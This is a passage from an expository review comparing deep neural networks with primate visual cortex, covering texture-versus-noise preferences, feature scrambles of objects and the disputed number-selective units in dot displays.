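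They used 25 texture families with 40 photographs each. They made the noise by scrambling the original photographs, whereas Freeman and colleagues scrambled the synthetic textures. The spectra of a synthetic texture and its noise therefore matched only as closely as the synthesis had reproduced the photograph's spectrum.

The average index was close to zero in the first layer of all three models and in the second layer of VGG and SHMAX. It was well above zero in the higher layers and generally rose from one layer to the next, although AlexNet's index fell from the second layer to the third. Untrained networks did not show the effect, but SHMAX, which learns without labels, did, so the effect does not depend on labels.

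Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, used the original 15 families and also tested two older kinds of model. HMAX is a hand-designed model of the visual system whose second layer compares its input with stored fragments of natural images. ScatNet applies fixed wave-like filters in both layers and has no learned weights. The researchers shrank the images, then gave each one a mean intensity of 0.5 and a contrast of 0.22. For each layer, they averaged the index over many random samples of about a hundred units.

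| Model | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet, random weights in second layer only | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| AlexNet, random weights in both layers | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| HMAX | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| ScatNet | −0.14 | 0.05 |

In trained AlexNet, 11% of first-layer units and 94% of second-layer units had a positive index. Stacking two layers by itself produced almost no preference, and most of the effect depended on training the second layer as well as the first.

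The small negative values in the first layers are expected from edge filters with no threshold, which respond slightly less to sparse images than to phase noise. The example of such a filter in the previous section would have an index of −0.06.

The two groups' results disagree above the second layer. Laskar and colleagues report average indices of −0.12, 0.05 and 0.01 for AlexNet's third, fourth and fifth layers, whereas Zhuang and colleagues found the strongest preference in the fifth. Image size may be part of the reason. Laskar and colleagues shrank their images to 64 pixels across, and with their settings the receptive field of a fourth-layer unit (the part of the input that can affect it) would be 71 pixels wide. But they say that full-size images gave qualitatively similar results, so other differences may matter more. For example, Zhuang and colleagues averaged over all positions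 and channels, while Laskar and colleagues sampled units near the centre of the image. The jump between AlexNet's first two layers is better established than a steady rise through all five, which is doubtful.

Laskar and colleagues also searched each layer for 103 units whose average index for each family came closest to that of the V2 neurons. The error below is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of 15 averages, measured on new images from the same families.

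| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| VGG, 16-layer version | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

In VGG the largest improvement came one layer later. Its receptive fields grow more slowly, reaching 16 pixels in the second layer and 44 in the third, compared with 39 in AlexNet's second layer. A layer's number is therefore a poor guide to where the effect should appear, and even poorer for transformers, whose units can combine information from distant parts of an image from the first layer.

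These fits are weaker evidence than they look, because a search through units with many different indices can usually find a subset whose average resembles almost any target. This explains how AlexNet's third layer could fit V2 better than its second layer did, even though the third layer responded more to noise on average. The search also mostly overfit the 15 texture families it was given. When Laskar and colleagues left out a whole family and predicted its index from the others, the error for AlexNet's second layer rose from 0.22 to 0.32, compared with 0.37 for a random selection of units with no fitting. The rank correlation with V2 fell from 0.80 to 0.46, below the 0.65 of the random selection.

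### Sparse firing makes the index larger

Zhuang and colleagues found that units in higher layers, which had stronger preferences for textures, also responded to fewer images. They measured this with lifetime sparseness, calculated from a unit's responses $r$ to 2,000 ordinary photographs:

$$S = 1 - \frac{(\mathrm{E}[r])^2}{\mathrm{E}[r^2]}$$

Here $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over images. A unit that responds equally to every image scores 0, and one that responds to only one image in a hundred scores 0.99.

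To test the connection, they trained versions of AlexNet and SHMAX with different penalties on activity. Layers that became sparser also had higher average indices, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.95 in the two AlexNet layers they manipulated. Replacing the ReLU with a sigmoid, a smooth function whose output is always above zero, reduced both sparseness and the index.

Zhuang and colleagues suggest that sparse firing underlies the preference for textures, but part of the connection follows from how the index is calculated. Suppose that a unit's sum before the ReLU is normally distributed for each kind of image, and that textures raise the mean by 0.2 standard deviations. Its d-prime before the ReLU is 0.2 at any threshold, but the index of its average activations after the ReLU varies with the threshold.

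| Threshold, in standard deviations | Share of noise images that activate the unit | Modulation index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.25 |

Raising the threshold makes the unit sparser and doubles the index, even though the unit separates textures from noise no better. The sigmoid result has a similar explanation. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, and this baseline cancels in the index's numerator but adds to its denominator.

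Sparseness can also spread out the scores of individual units. When a unit responds to few images, most of the pairs that count contain only one response, and each of these contributes either 1 or −1. Zhuang and colleagues found that the sparsest units had the most extreme indices in both directions, though more of them favoured textures than noise. Sparseness alone doesn't explain this imbalance, since untrained networks with similar sparseness didn't prefer textures. Training seems to create a difference between responses to textures and noise, which sparseness then amplifies. Repeating the penalty experiment with d-prime measured before the ReLU would show whether sparser training also increases the underlying difference.

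### What equal spectra rule out

Equal spectra rule out mean intensity, overall image contrast and the balance of coarse and fine patterns as explanations for a texture preference, but not the sparseness of a single filter's outputs. The edge filter in the previous section, with a threshold of 2 standard deviations, would have an index above 0.4 for photographs against phase noise, even though it doesn't combine information from different filters. A positive index in a higher layer could therefore come from a high threshold and a few strong edges.

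One could test this with a third set of images that match each filter's distribution of outputs but not the correlations between filters. Heeger and Bergen's 1995 texture synthesis method could generate them. If a unit responded to these images as strongly as to the full textures, sparse filter outputs would be enough to explain its preference.

Local contrast is another possible explanation. Even when a texture and its matched noise have the same overall contrast, the texture's contrast can vary from patch to patch, and a unit with a threshold or saturation may respond to that variation. Textures reduce the problem because they look similar everywhere, unlike scenes with smooth sky above dense foliage, but the problem remains for a unit that sees only a small patch.

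Receptive-field size has been tested more directly. V2 neurons have larger receptive fields than V1 neurons, which gives them more opportunity to respond to correlations across position. Freeman and colleagues found no relation between receptive-field size and the index within either area. When they compared subsets of V1 and V2 neurons with the same average receptive-field size, the difference in index shrank by only 9%. Limiting the texture to the area inside V2 neurons' receptive fields weakened the preference but did not abolish it.

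Zhuang and colleagues built networks with two parallel paths so that units in neighbouring layers could have receptive fields of the same size, and the higher layer still had the higher index. Within a layer, larger receptive fields raised the index in two of three SHMAX comparisons but not in a small convolutional network. These results and the late onset in VGG suggest that a unit's receptive field must cover enough of the texture for the preference to appear, but that a large receptive field is not enough without suitable processing.

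Familiarity might also explain the preference, since networks trained on photographs might respond more to images that look natural. Zhuang and colleagues trained SHMAX and the small convolutional network on the noise images alone. The networks' higher layers still preferred textures, though less strongly than after training on photographs. Familiarity may therefore add to the effect but can't account for all of it.

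### A texture detector or sensitivity to correlations

None of these results shows that a unit detects texture. Phase noise is itself a texture, because it looks much the same everywhere. A texture detector would have to respond to both the synthetic textures and the noise, and respond less to a single object on a plain background. Neither network study tested responses to such an object.

A simple unit illustrates the more modest interpretation. Suppose it adds the coarse and fine energies at each position in the earlier table, subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU. For the sharp edge, the sums are 8, 0, 0 and 0, so the unit responds with 3 at the first position. For the separated responses, the sums are 4, 0, 4 and 0, so it does not respond, and its modulation index is 1. Without the threshold, both images would produce the same total and the index would be zero. The unit responds to energy at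 two scales in the same place, which a texture with many sharp edges has at many positions.

*Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* supports this interpretation. Its model V2 cells are weighted combinations of V1 inputs, with no special mechanism for texture, yet on average they preferred textures more strongly than V1 cells did in a test with 97 texture families.

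If units represented particular textures, they should respond similarly to different pictures from one family and differently to other families. Laskar and colleagues measured the ratio of response variance between families to variance between pictures of the same family. It was 0.18 in AlexNet's first layer and 0.29 in its second, compared with 0.40 in V1 and 0.63 in V2. AlexNet's second layer distinguished families better than its first, but its individual units still varied more than three times as much within families as between them.

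Freeman and colleagues measured how well thousands of online participants distinguished texture from noise in 494 families, to find out which correlations matter. A regression on the texture statistics explained 66% of the variation in sensitivity between families. Correlations of energy across scale contributed most, followed by those across position and orientation, while the skewness and kurtosis of pixel values contributed almost nothing. Zhuang and colleagues found broadly similar contributions when they predicted the index of the top layers of their models. These are associations across families in which many statistics vary together, so a stronger test would change one group of correlations while holding the others at their values in the noise.

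### Steps between noise and texture

The same synthesis can produce a graded contrast. Let $p_{\text{nat}}$ be the list of statistics for a texture photograph and $p_{\text{noise}}$ the list for noise with the same spectrum. Freeman and colleagues mixed the two lists in proportion $\alpha$ and generated images to match the result:

$$p = \alpha\, p_{\text{nat}} + (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{noise}}$$

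Both ends have the same spectrum, so every mixture should have it too. Mixing statistics also avoids the bright spot that averaging phases can produce. In the laboratory, people saw ten levels of $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.8 and picked the odd one out of three images. Performance rose with $\alpha$, and the $\alpha$ needed for about 75% correct differed between families. The neurons' indices came from only the two ends of the series.

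An ordered response would show that a unit is sensitive to something in the list besides the spectrum, but not which item, because $\alpha$ changes all the correlations at once, along with pixel skewness and kurtosis. The statistics are also averages over the whole image, so a value halfway between noise and texture could mean weak structure everywhere or strong structure in half the image. A unit with a high threshold would respond very differently to the two. Mapping local energy at each step would show which kind of image the synthesis had produced.

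### Crossing texture with image contrast

When image contrast is equal across the series, the results can't show how large the texture effect is compared with the effect of image contrast. Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, measured both effects in a factorial design. They showed two awake macaques textures and noise from five families at seven levels of image contrast, each half the next higher level. They recorded groups of neurons at sites in V1, V2 and V4, a later visual area.

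At full image contrast, the average d-prime between texture and noise was −0.07 in V1, 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4. The gap between V2 and V4 was larger than in the researchers' earlier work, possibly because these textures were coarser. The size of a texture preference appears to depend on the textures used as well as on the visual area.

When texture and noise differed in image contrast, V2 responded more on average to whichever had the higher contrast. Halving the image contrast of the textures reversed the apparent preference. In V4, textures sometimes produced the stronger response even at lower image contrast, but a large enough difference reversed the preference there too. An experimenter who had not equated image contrast could therefore have found a preference for texture, no preference or a preference for noise in the same neurons.

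The effect of image contrast also depended on whether the image was a texture or noise. V4 sites reached half their maximum response at a contrast of 0.022 for textures and 0.039 for noise. In V2 the values were 0.044 and 0.054, and in V1 they were almost equal.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether groups of sites carried information that was lost in the averages. Using 32 sites at a time, they trained one linear classifier to distinguish textures from noise and another to distinguish high from low image contrast. They then removed from the first classifier any component it shared with the second, and tested the corrected classifier on the difficult cases, in which the texture had less image contrast than the noise. The correction raised d-prime from −0.25 to 1.6 in V4 and from −0.79 to 0.45 in V2. In V1, d-prime was only 0.12 after the correction. The method worked best for groups whose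 sites differed widely in their preference for texture. A network layer could likewise carry clear information about structure even if image contrast had the larger effect on most of its units.

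## Objects against scrambles with the same local features

Textures and noise can show that a unit responds to coincidences between filters, but neither contains an object. To test whether a unit responds to the arrangement of an object's parts, a researcher can compare a photograph with a scramble that has the same local features in different places. A scrambled bear might still have fur, claws and eyes, but no head or outline. If the local features are equal and a unit responds more to the photograph, the arrangement must be the reason.

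Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, found that category-selective regions of the brain, such as those that respond most to faces, did not distinguish photographs from scrambles of this kind. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, were similarly insensitive to the difference. Other experiments have found that networks do use the arrangement of features, at least over part of an object. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the groups made their scrambles and what they trained their networks on.

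### How network features produce a scramble

Portilla and Simoncelli's textures preserve correlations between simple edge filters, which is too little to preserve an eye or a claw. Gatys and colleagues replaced the edge filters with the channels of a network trained to recognise objects. As *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) explains, their method summarises an image by Gram matrices. If $F_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$, and the layer has $N$ positions, the entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is

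$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

The Gram matrices contain average products of channel responses, as in Portilla and Simoncelli's model, so they do not record where in the image two channels respond together. The synthesis then works as before, with these matrices as the statistics to match.

Suppose that one channel responds to eyes and another to mouths, and that the layer has four positions from top to bottom.

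| | Eye channel | Mouth channel |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| Scramble | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

Both images have a mean squared activation of 1 in each channel and an average product of 0 between the channels, so their Gram matrices are identical, even though the scramble has its mouth above its eyes.

Jagadeesh and Gardner varied the degree of scrambling by changing the size of the pooling regions, the parts of the image in which the program matches the statistics separately. With one region for the whole image, an eye can end up anywhere. If the program matches the upper and lower halves separately, the scramble in the table no longer matches the photograph, because the eye channel's mean square in the upper half is 2 for the photograph and 0 for the scramble. Smaller regions restrict where features can appear even further, so the scramble looks more like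 the original.

The choice of layer also determines how large a feature can be. In VGG-19, the network that Gatys and colleagues used, a unit's receptive field is 6 pixels wide after the first pooling layer, and 16, 52 and 124 pixels wide after the next three. Matching only early layers preserves short edges and patches of colour. Matching later layers can preserve whole parts, which leaves less arrangement to scramble. Grading a series by layer therefore changes the features themselves, unlike grading it by pooling region, which mainly changes how far the features can move.

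### What people and visual cortex distinguish

People are very good at noticing misplaced features in an object or scene, but not in a texture. Jagadeesh and Gardner measured this with an odd-one-out task, in which people chose the most different of three pictures. A researcher can apply the same test to a brain region by comparing its patterns of activity. If the pattern for a photograph differs more from the patterns for two scrambles than those two patterns differ from each other, the region distinguishes the photograph from the scrambles.

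In category-selective cortex, the photographs did not stand out from their scrambles. The same regions did distinguish pictures of different categories, so the measurements were not too noisy to detect any difference. Jagadeesh and Gardner concluded that these regions represent complex, texture-like features that other parts of the brain can use to identify objects. A region can therefore respond more to faces than to cars because of the features that faces contain, even if the arrangement of those features makes little difference.

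Some later work supports this interpretation. *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* used scrambles matched at different layers of a network. People could categorize some of the simplest scrambles better than chance, especially when the categories were broad, the objects were natural and the images were in colour. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, near the top of the visual hierarchy. The neurons responded reliably to both the shape and the texture of unfamiliar objects, but their responses grouped images by texture more than by shape.

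*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) used neurons' responses to guide two image generators, one that tended to produce textures and one that tended to produce objects. The neurons' preference shifted gradually towards the object generator from lower to higher visual areas. The generators differed in architecture and training as well as in their images, so the shift cannot be attributed to the arrangement of features alone. It does suggest that higher areas need more than a collection of loose features to respond strongly.

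Category-selective cortex may still contain information about arrangement despite the null result. Functional MRI averages the activity of many neurons, and a distance between patterns may miss a small but consistent difference. In V4, Lee and colleagues found clear information about texture only after removing the larger effect of image contrast. The effect of arrangement may also depend on the task, as the effect of showing an object depended on naming in Friston and Price's experiment. Jagadeesh's doctoral thesis, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), presents evidence that attention is necessary to turn texture-like representations into a form better suited to perceiving objects.

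### Moving the features inside a network

*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck, 2023) tests whether networks learn anything from how the patches of an image are arranged. Brendel and Bethge (2019) had shown that networks whose units see only small patches can classify ImageNet photographs almost as well as ordinary networks, which raised the possibility that ordinary networks also just add up evidence from separate patches. To test this, Farahat and colleagues scrambled a network's internal features instead of its input images.

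They first trained a base network whose last convolutional units had receptive fields 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide, for images 224 pixels wide. They then froze its weights and passed its features to a follow-up network that could combine them across the whole image. In one version, they left the features in place. In another, they moved all the channels at each position together to a new position, using the same permutation for every image.

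A fixed permutation destroys no information, because it can be reversed. But the filters in the follow-up network combine neighbouring positions, which after the permutation come from unrelated parts of the picture. If the network only added up local evidence, the permutation should make little difference.

The results depended on the training images. For the Sketchy dataset, which has 75,471 line drawings in 125 classes, adding the follow-up network greatly improved accuracy when the base network had small receptive fields. Permuting the features reduced this improvement. For ImageNet and a set of 37,322 animal photographs, the follow-up network helped less, and permuting the features eliminated the benefit. A follow-up network that processed each position separately improved accuracy only slightly on any dataset, so the benefit did not come just from adding layers.

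Farahat and colleagues also trained follow-up networks on features in their original positions, then shuffled the features at random during testing. Accuracy fell most for drawings, less for ImageNet and least for animals. The fall was largest when the base network had small receptive fields, and much smaller when features moved only to neighbouring positions. They took the smaller fall under local shuffling as evidence that accuracy dropped because the global arrangement was lost, not because the features were shuffled at all. This control is helpful but incomplete, because neighbouring features often resemble each other, so a local shuffle also keeps the input closer to what the follow-up network was trained on.

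Shuffling affects some ImageNet classes much more than others, which an average over classes does not show. Farahat and colleagues scored each class with f1, which combines the share of its images that the network finds with how often the network is right when it names the class. With 11-pixel receptive fields, the ImageNet classes that the network had classified reliably kept between 5% and 91% of their score after shuffling. Rapeseed fields, brain coral and zebras, which have distinctive surface patterns, were among the least affected, and water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. Classes in the animal dataset all kept between 61% and 96% of their score.

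Farahat and colleagues concluded that these networks learned arrangements of intermediate size, larger than a small edge or patch but usually much smaller than the object. Even for drawings, increasing the base network's receptive fields beyond 47 by 47 pixels, about 4% of the image, barely improved accuracy.

Another test repeatedly cropped each image to 75% of its width and height to find the smallest piece that a network could still classify. Networks with large receptive fields succeeded with smaller pieces, which fits the idea that they had learned more distinctive features. But the procedure enlarged each piece to full size before testing it. If a piece was originally a quarter of the image's width, an 11-pixel receptive field would span less than 3 of its original pixels. The enlargement may therefore have further disadvantaged networks with small receptive fields.

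### Disrupted shapes and altered contours

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had reached the more negative conclusion that AlexNet and VGG-19 had access to local relations between edges but not to global shape. When pictures disrupted an object's overall shape but preserved its local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as they had for the ordinary shapes. When pictures preserved the overall shape but changed the local contours, people had no difficulty, but the networks no longer classified the objects correctly.

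The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because the two manipulations had opposite effects on people and networks. General damage to the images cannot explain why the networks gave the same labels after the overall shape was broken up. It could still explain why they failed when the contours changed, since new contours add edges that were rare in the networks' training photographs.

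Both networks also did poorly on unfamiliar images elsewhere in the study. Neither network's first choice was correct for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings. VGG-19 had "envelope" among its top five guesses for 19 of the outlines, probably because photographs of white envelopes with black writing also show thin dark lines on a white background. Farahat and colleagues found that networks trained on drawings did use the arrangement of local features. The failure on outlines therefore shows what AlexNet and VGG-19 had learned from photographs, and is weak evidence about what convolutional networks can learn.

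Baker and colleagues also point out that a network might contain information about shape without using it to choose a label, because other cues dominate. They call this the latency problem. It applies to all three lines of work, which measured different things, so a network could pass any one of these tests and fail another. Baker's test and Farahat's test-time shuffling show whether a classification changes. Farahat's permuted training shows whether a network can learn from neighbouring features. Jagadeesh and Gardner's comparison of activity patterns shows whether arrangement makes a large difference to the representation.

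### What each scramble adds or removes

The traditional way to scramble an object is to cut the picture into a grid of tiles and rearrange them. This keeps every pixel, so the histogram is unchanged, but it creates straight edges wherever tiles with different shades meet, and cuts through parts of the object. *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces* describes grid scrambling as the common control in tests of object selectivity, and used a texture model to measure how the scrambling changes an image's features.

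Simple arithmetic shows how many units such borders affect. If tiles are $T$ pixels wide and a receptive field is $R$ pixels wide, with $R$ no larger than $T$, the share of positions at which the field crosses a border is

$$1 - \left(\frac{T - R + 1}{T}\right)^2$$

The table applies this to an image 224 pixels wide.

| Receptive field | 4 × 4 grid, 56-pixel tiles | 8 × 8 grid, 28-pixel tiles |
|---|---|---|
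| 3 pixels | 7% | 14% |
| 11 pixels | 33% | 59% |
| 23 pixels | 63% | 95% |
| 47 pixels | 97% | 100% |

In an 8 × 8 grid, nearly every 23-pixel receptive field contains a false border or a severed part. A unit that responded only to a local feature could lose its response as the grid became finer, even if the arrangement of the whole object had no effect on it. A unit that responds to straight edges could instead respond more. *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)* reports that V1, V2 and V3 all responded more to scrambled than to intact images, although the difference was smaller in V3. Scrambling therefore changed the input to later areas as well as the arrangement of the parts.

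Scrambles made from Gram matrices avoid tile borders but can lose features that the chosen layers do not capture. The texture model in *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces* uses edge filters, and people identified objects no better than chance from textures that matched the originals on every feature the model measured. People could still recognise a category in some of the network-made scrambles described earlier. If a brain region distinguished photographs from the edge-filter textures, the loss of parts such as eyes and paws could explain the difference. Attributing the difference to arrangement would require scrambles that preserve those parts.

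Shuffling features inside a network preserves each feature exactly, but because neighbouring receptive fields overlap, it puts features side by side that no real image could produce together. Larger features overlap more. In Farahat's base networks, neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart, so adjacent 11-pixel fields share 27% of their width and adjacent 227-pixel fields share 96%. Shuffling changes the large features less partly because many of them contain almost the same picture. This similarity could explain why shuffling them reduces accuracy less, although Farahat and colleagues favour the explanation that large features already contain the necessary arrangement.

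### When the scramble comes from a similar network

Testing one network (B) with scrambles made from the features of another (A) creates a circularity. The program that makes a scramble removes the differences between it and the photograph in network A's features. If network B has learned similar features, it will tend to respond similarly to the two images, however well it can represent arrangement in other tests.

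One can see part of this effect in the mathematics. Consider a new unit that adds up A's channels at each position, with weights $w_i$. Before any threshold, its mean squared output is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_i w_i F_i(p)\Big)^2 = \sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j G_{ij}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the weights and the Gram matrix. The photograph and the scramble have the same Gram matrix, so the unit's mean squared output is the same for both, whatever its weights. If such a sum closely approximates a unit in network B, the scramble already matches most of that unit's response to the photograph. Only the part of the response that A's channels can't reproduce can change the result.

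Some responses can still differ after the matching. As in the earlier example of a line and noise, activations with the same mean square can have different averages. A filter that combines several positions can also respond to arrangements that the Gram matrix leaves out. The matching therefore causes part of a weak difference in network B, and how much it causes depends on how similar the two networks are.

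This weakens the evidence that ImageNet-trained networks are insensitive to arrangement more than it weakens the brain result, because a brain region's features are less likely to match those of the network used to make the scrambles. The brain result is still affected to the extent that visual cortex and the network share features, since matching the network's responses then matches the brain's as well. A feature-matched control is meant to do this, but the conclusion then applies only to arrangement beyond those features, not within them, such as the position of a pupil in an eye.

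A scramble that matches a photograph in one network may differ from it in another for reasons unrelated to the arrangement of parts. Feather, McDermott and colleagues (2023) made model metamers, images that produce the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a model. Metamers made from late stages were often completely unrecognisable to people. Those that people could recognise were usually recognisable to other models too, suggesting that each model is insensitive to some image differences that other models respond to.

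Several checks address both errors. A researcher can make scrambles from networks that differ in architecture and training, and test every network on every set. If a network is insensitive to scrambling only when the scrambles come from a similar network, the matching probably produced the insensitivity. Calculating the tested network's own Gram matrices for each photograph and scramble would show how well their features match in that network. Two scrambles of the same photograph provide a baseline, because they also differ in arrangement but neither shows an object. Jagadeesh and Gardner's comparison between categories shows that the measure can detect a difference when the features differ.

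The best check is a scramble made without matching a network's features. An experimenter could rearrange whole parts of an object on a plain background, spaced far enough apart to avoid creating new borders, although this would still change the object's outline.

### Arrangement in newer networks

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) introduced visual anagram pairs in which the same pieces are arranged to show one kind of object in one picture and a different kind in the other. A network's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it recognises both objects. A network that classified images by adding up evidence from separate pieces would give both pictures the same label, so it would get at most one of them right.

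Scores varied widely across 86 pretrained networks. Transformers trained without labels or on paired images and text, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, scored highest. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor the usual measure of whether a network favours shape or texture fully explained the ranking. Networks with higher scores also did better on other tasks that depend on shape. A network that uses only small patches of the image scored at chance, so the seams between pieces did not reveal the answers.

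These results limit how far one can generalise from older ImageNet-trained networks, but the test also has limits. A diffusion model generated the anagrams, so they include only arrangements it could produce. They also test whole objects and do not show whether a network represents an object as a combination of distinct parts.

*When Models See Wholes* examined how the high-scoring networks achieve their scores. Transformers divide an image into patches and use self-attention, which lets the representation of each patch draw on all the others. In the best networks, the deeper layers retained information about each patch's position, while the representation of its content gradually included more information about its surroundings. Blocking the influence of surrounding patches in the intermediate layers made the Configural Shape Score collapse. This is better evidence that the networks use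 arrangement than a difference in activation would be, because they lost the ability when the proposed mechanism was blocked.

Convolutional networks can also learn to link distant features. *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* (John, 2025) describes a study at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which Fenil Doshi, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez tested AlexNet on contour integration, the linking of separate oriented fragments into an outline. Many neuroscientists had assumed that this requires feedback connections, which AlexNet lacks. The network failed at first but did much better after further training on contours.

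Training on contours that curved gradually, by about 20 degrees, gave the best results and generalised to a wide range of other curvatures. Training on different curvatures did not generalise as well. Contours that bend by about 20 degrees are the most common in natural images, and people are most sensitive to them.

The researchers also built "pinhole" versions of the network, which restricted the receptive fields of most layers and then added top layers whose receptive fields covered the whole image. These did much worse than networks whose receptive fields grew steadily from layer to layer. Farahat's follow-up networks, which did benefit from arrangement, also combined features over gradually larger areas. Covering the whole image only at the end evidently works much less well than combining neighbouring features along the way.

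AlexNet needed extra training to integrate contours, so its success does not conflict with the insensitivity to feature arrangement that Jagadeesh and Gardner found in networks trained only on ImageNet. A researcher could connect the two results by showing AlexNet the same feature-matched scrambles before and after contour training. If its responses began to distinguish photographs from scrambles, learning to join edges would have made it more sensitive to how an object's features are arranged. If they did not, the benefit of contour training would not have extended to objects.

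## Dot displays and number-selective units

An experimenter can rearrange an object's parts without changing the parts, but can't change the number of dots in a display without changing something else. Adding dots increases their total area and edge length unless the experimenter shrinks them, and then dot size changes along with number. Researchers have still used displays that vary the number of dots, usually from 1 to 30, to look for units that respond to number itself.

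Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network to classify ImageNet photographs, then showed it dot displays and recorded the responses of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer. They classed 3,601 of the units (9.6%) as number-selective. Each of these responded most, on average, to a preferred number of dots and less to numbers further from it. The response curves had nearly the same width on a logarithmic scale of number, as they do for number-selective neurons in monkeys. Because the network had not been trained on number, Nasr and colleagues concluded that a sense of number can arise as a by-product of learning to recognise objects.

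### What the three sets of dots equate

The displays showed 1 dot or an even number of dots from 2 to 30, which makes 16 numbers. Nasr and colleagues drew seven images of each number in each of three sets, for a total of 336 images.

| Set | Held constant | Changes with number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average dot radius, about 7 pixels | Total area, total edge length |
| Equal area | Total area, 1,200 pixels; average distance between dots, 90 to 100 pixels | Dot size, total edge length |
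| Equal outline | Convex hull, for more than 4 dots | Dots per unit area |

The convex hull is the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the dots. The equal-outline set also mixed circles with ellipses, rectangles and triangles.

Equating total area is a strong control because, in a black-and-white image, it also equates mean intensity and image contrast. If dots cover a share $f$ of the image, the image contrast is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. In the standard set, each dot covers about 154 of the image's 50,176 pixels, so image contrast rises from 0.06 for one dot to 0.29 for 30. In the equal-area set, it stays at 0.15.

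Edge length still changes. For $n$ circles of radius $r$, the total area is $A = n\pi r^2$ and the total edge length is $P = 2\pi r n$. Squaring $P$ and dividing by $A$ removes the radius:

$$n = \frac{P^2}{4\pi A}$$

If two displays each contain equal-sized circles and match in both total area and total edge length, they must contain the same number of circles. In the equal-area set, total edge length rises from 123 pixels for one dot to 673 pixels for 30. Holding edge length constant instead would make total area fall as dots were added.

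Varying dot size within a display makes it possible to match both total area and total edge length across different numbers of dots, as with two dots of radius 5 and three dots with radii of 6.67, 1.67 and 1.67. But the three-dot display has a larger biggest dot and more varied sizes, and a unit could respond to either difference. Number also equals total area divided by average dot area, and it equals the area of the convex hull multiplied by the density of dots within it. An experimenter who varies number can therefore hold one quantity in each pair constant, but not both.

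Nasr and colleagues describe their equal-area set as also equating density, because it holds the average distance between dots at 90 pixels. That average must be over all pairs of dots, since thirty dots can't all lie 90 pixels from their nearest neighbours in an image 224 pixels wide. Holding it constant spreads the dots over a region of roughly the same size however many there are, so images with more dots have more dots per unit area, as in the equal-outline set. A unit that responded to crowding could therefore pass both controls.

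### How the number of images affects the count

Since no single set can equate everything, Nasr and colleagues looked for units that responded to number the same way in all three sets. They used a two-way analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a unit's activation into an effect of number, an effect of set, an interaction between the two, and a remainder. A unit counted as number-selective if the effect of number was significant (p < 0.01) and neither the effect of set nor the interaction was.

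Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that 336 images were far too few for tests on 37,632 units. They repeated the analysis with between 5 and 100 images for each combination of number and set. With 20 images instead of 7, the share of number-selective units fell from 9.6% to about 2%, and with 80 it reached zero. An untrained network with the same architecture had a larger share on the original test images, 12.8%, which also fell steeply as they added images. Zhang and Wu concluded that the original finding was incorrect.

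Their results undermine the 9.6% figure, but chance is probably not the main reason. If activations had nothing to do with number or set, about 1% of units would pass the test for number by accident, and nearly all of those would pass the other two. That makes roughly 370 units, a tenth of what Nasr and colleagues found. This estimate is rough because the analysis assumes normally distributed activations, and rectified units often output zero. The share that passes by accident also doesn't depend on the number of images, so if chance were the whole explanation, the share should have levelled off near 1% instead of falling to zero.

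The fall to zero is better explained by the other two conditions, which treat a non-significant difference as no difference. A unit might respond 0.2 standard deviations more to one set of images than to another. With 7 images per combination, each set contains 112 images and the difference is 1.5 standard errors, too small to be significant. With 80 images per combination, each set contains 1,280 images and the same difference is 5 standard errors, so the same unit no longer qualifies. Collecting more data makes the criterion stricter until hardly any unit can meet it.

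Zhang and Wu trained a network to name the number of dots, and its results support this explanation. They trained it on all three sets, with the same label for a given number in each, so it learned to ignore the differences between sets. About 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per combination.

A criterion based on effect size would avoid the problem. A researcher could require, for example, that number explain at least 10% of the variation in a unit's activation and that set and interaction together explain less than 1%. More images would make the estimates more precise without making the criterion harder to meet.

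### Preferred numbers and fresh images

Noise is a more serious problem for the response curves. Each unit has 16 averages, one for each number, and each average comes from 21 images. If the activations were random, the highest of the 16 would lie about 0.39 standard deviations above the unit's overall mean by chance. Nasr and colleagues took the number with the highest average as the unit's preferred number, pooled units with the same preference and rescaled the pooled curve to run from 0 to 1. This procedure would produce a sharp peak at the preferred number even from random activations. But the rest of the curve would be flat, so the gradual slopes they found on either side of the peak suggest that similar numbers produce similar responses.

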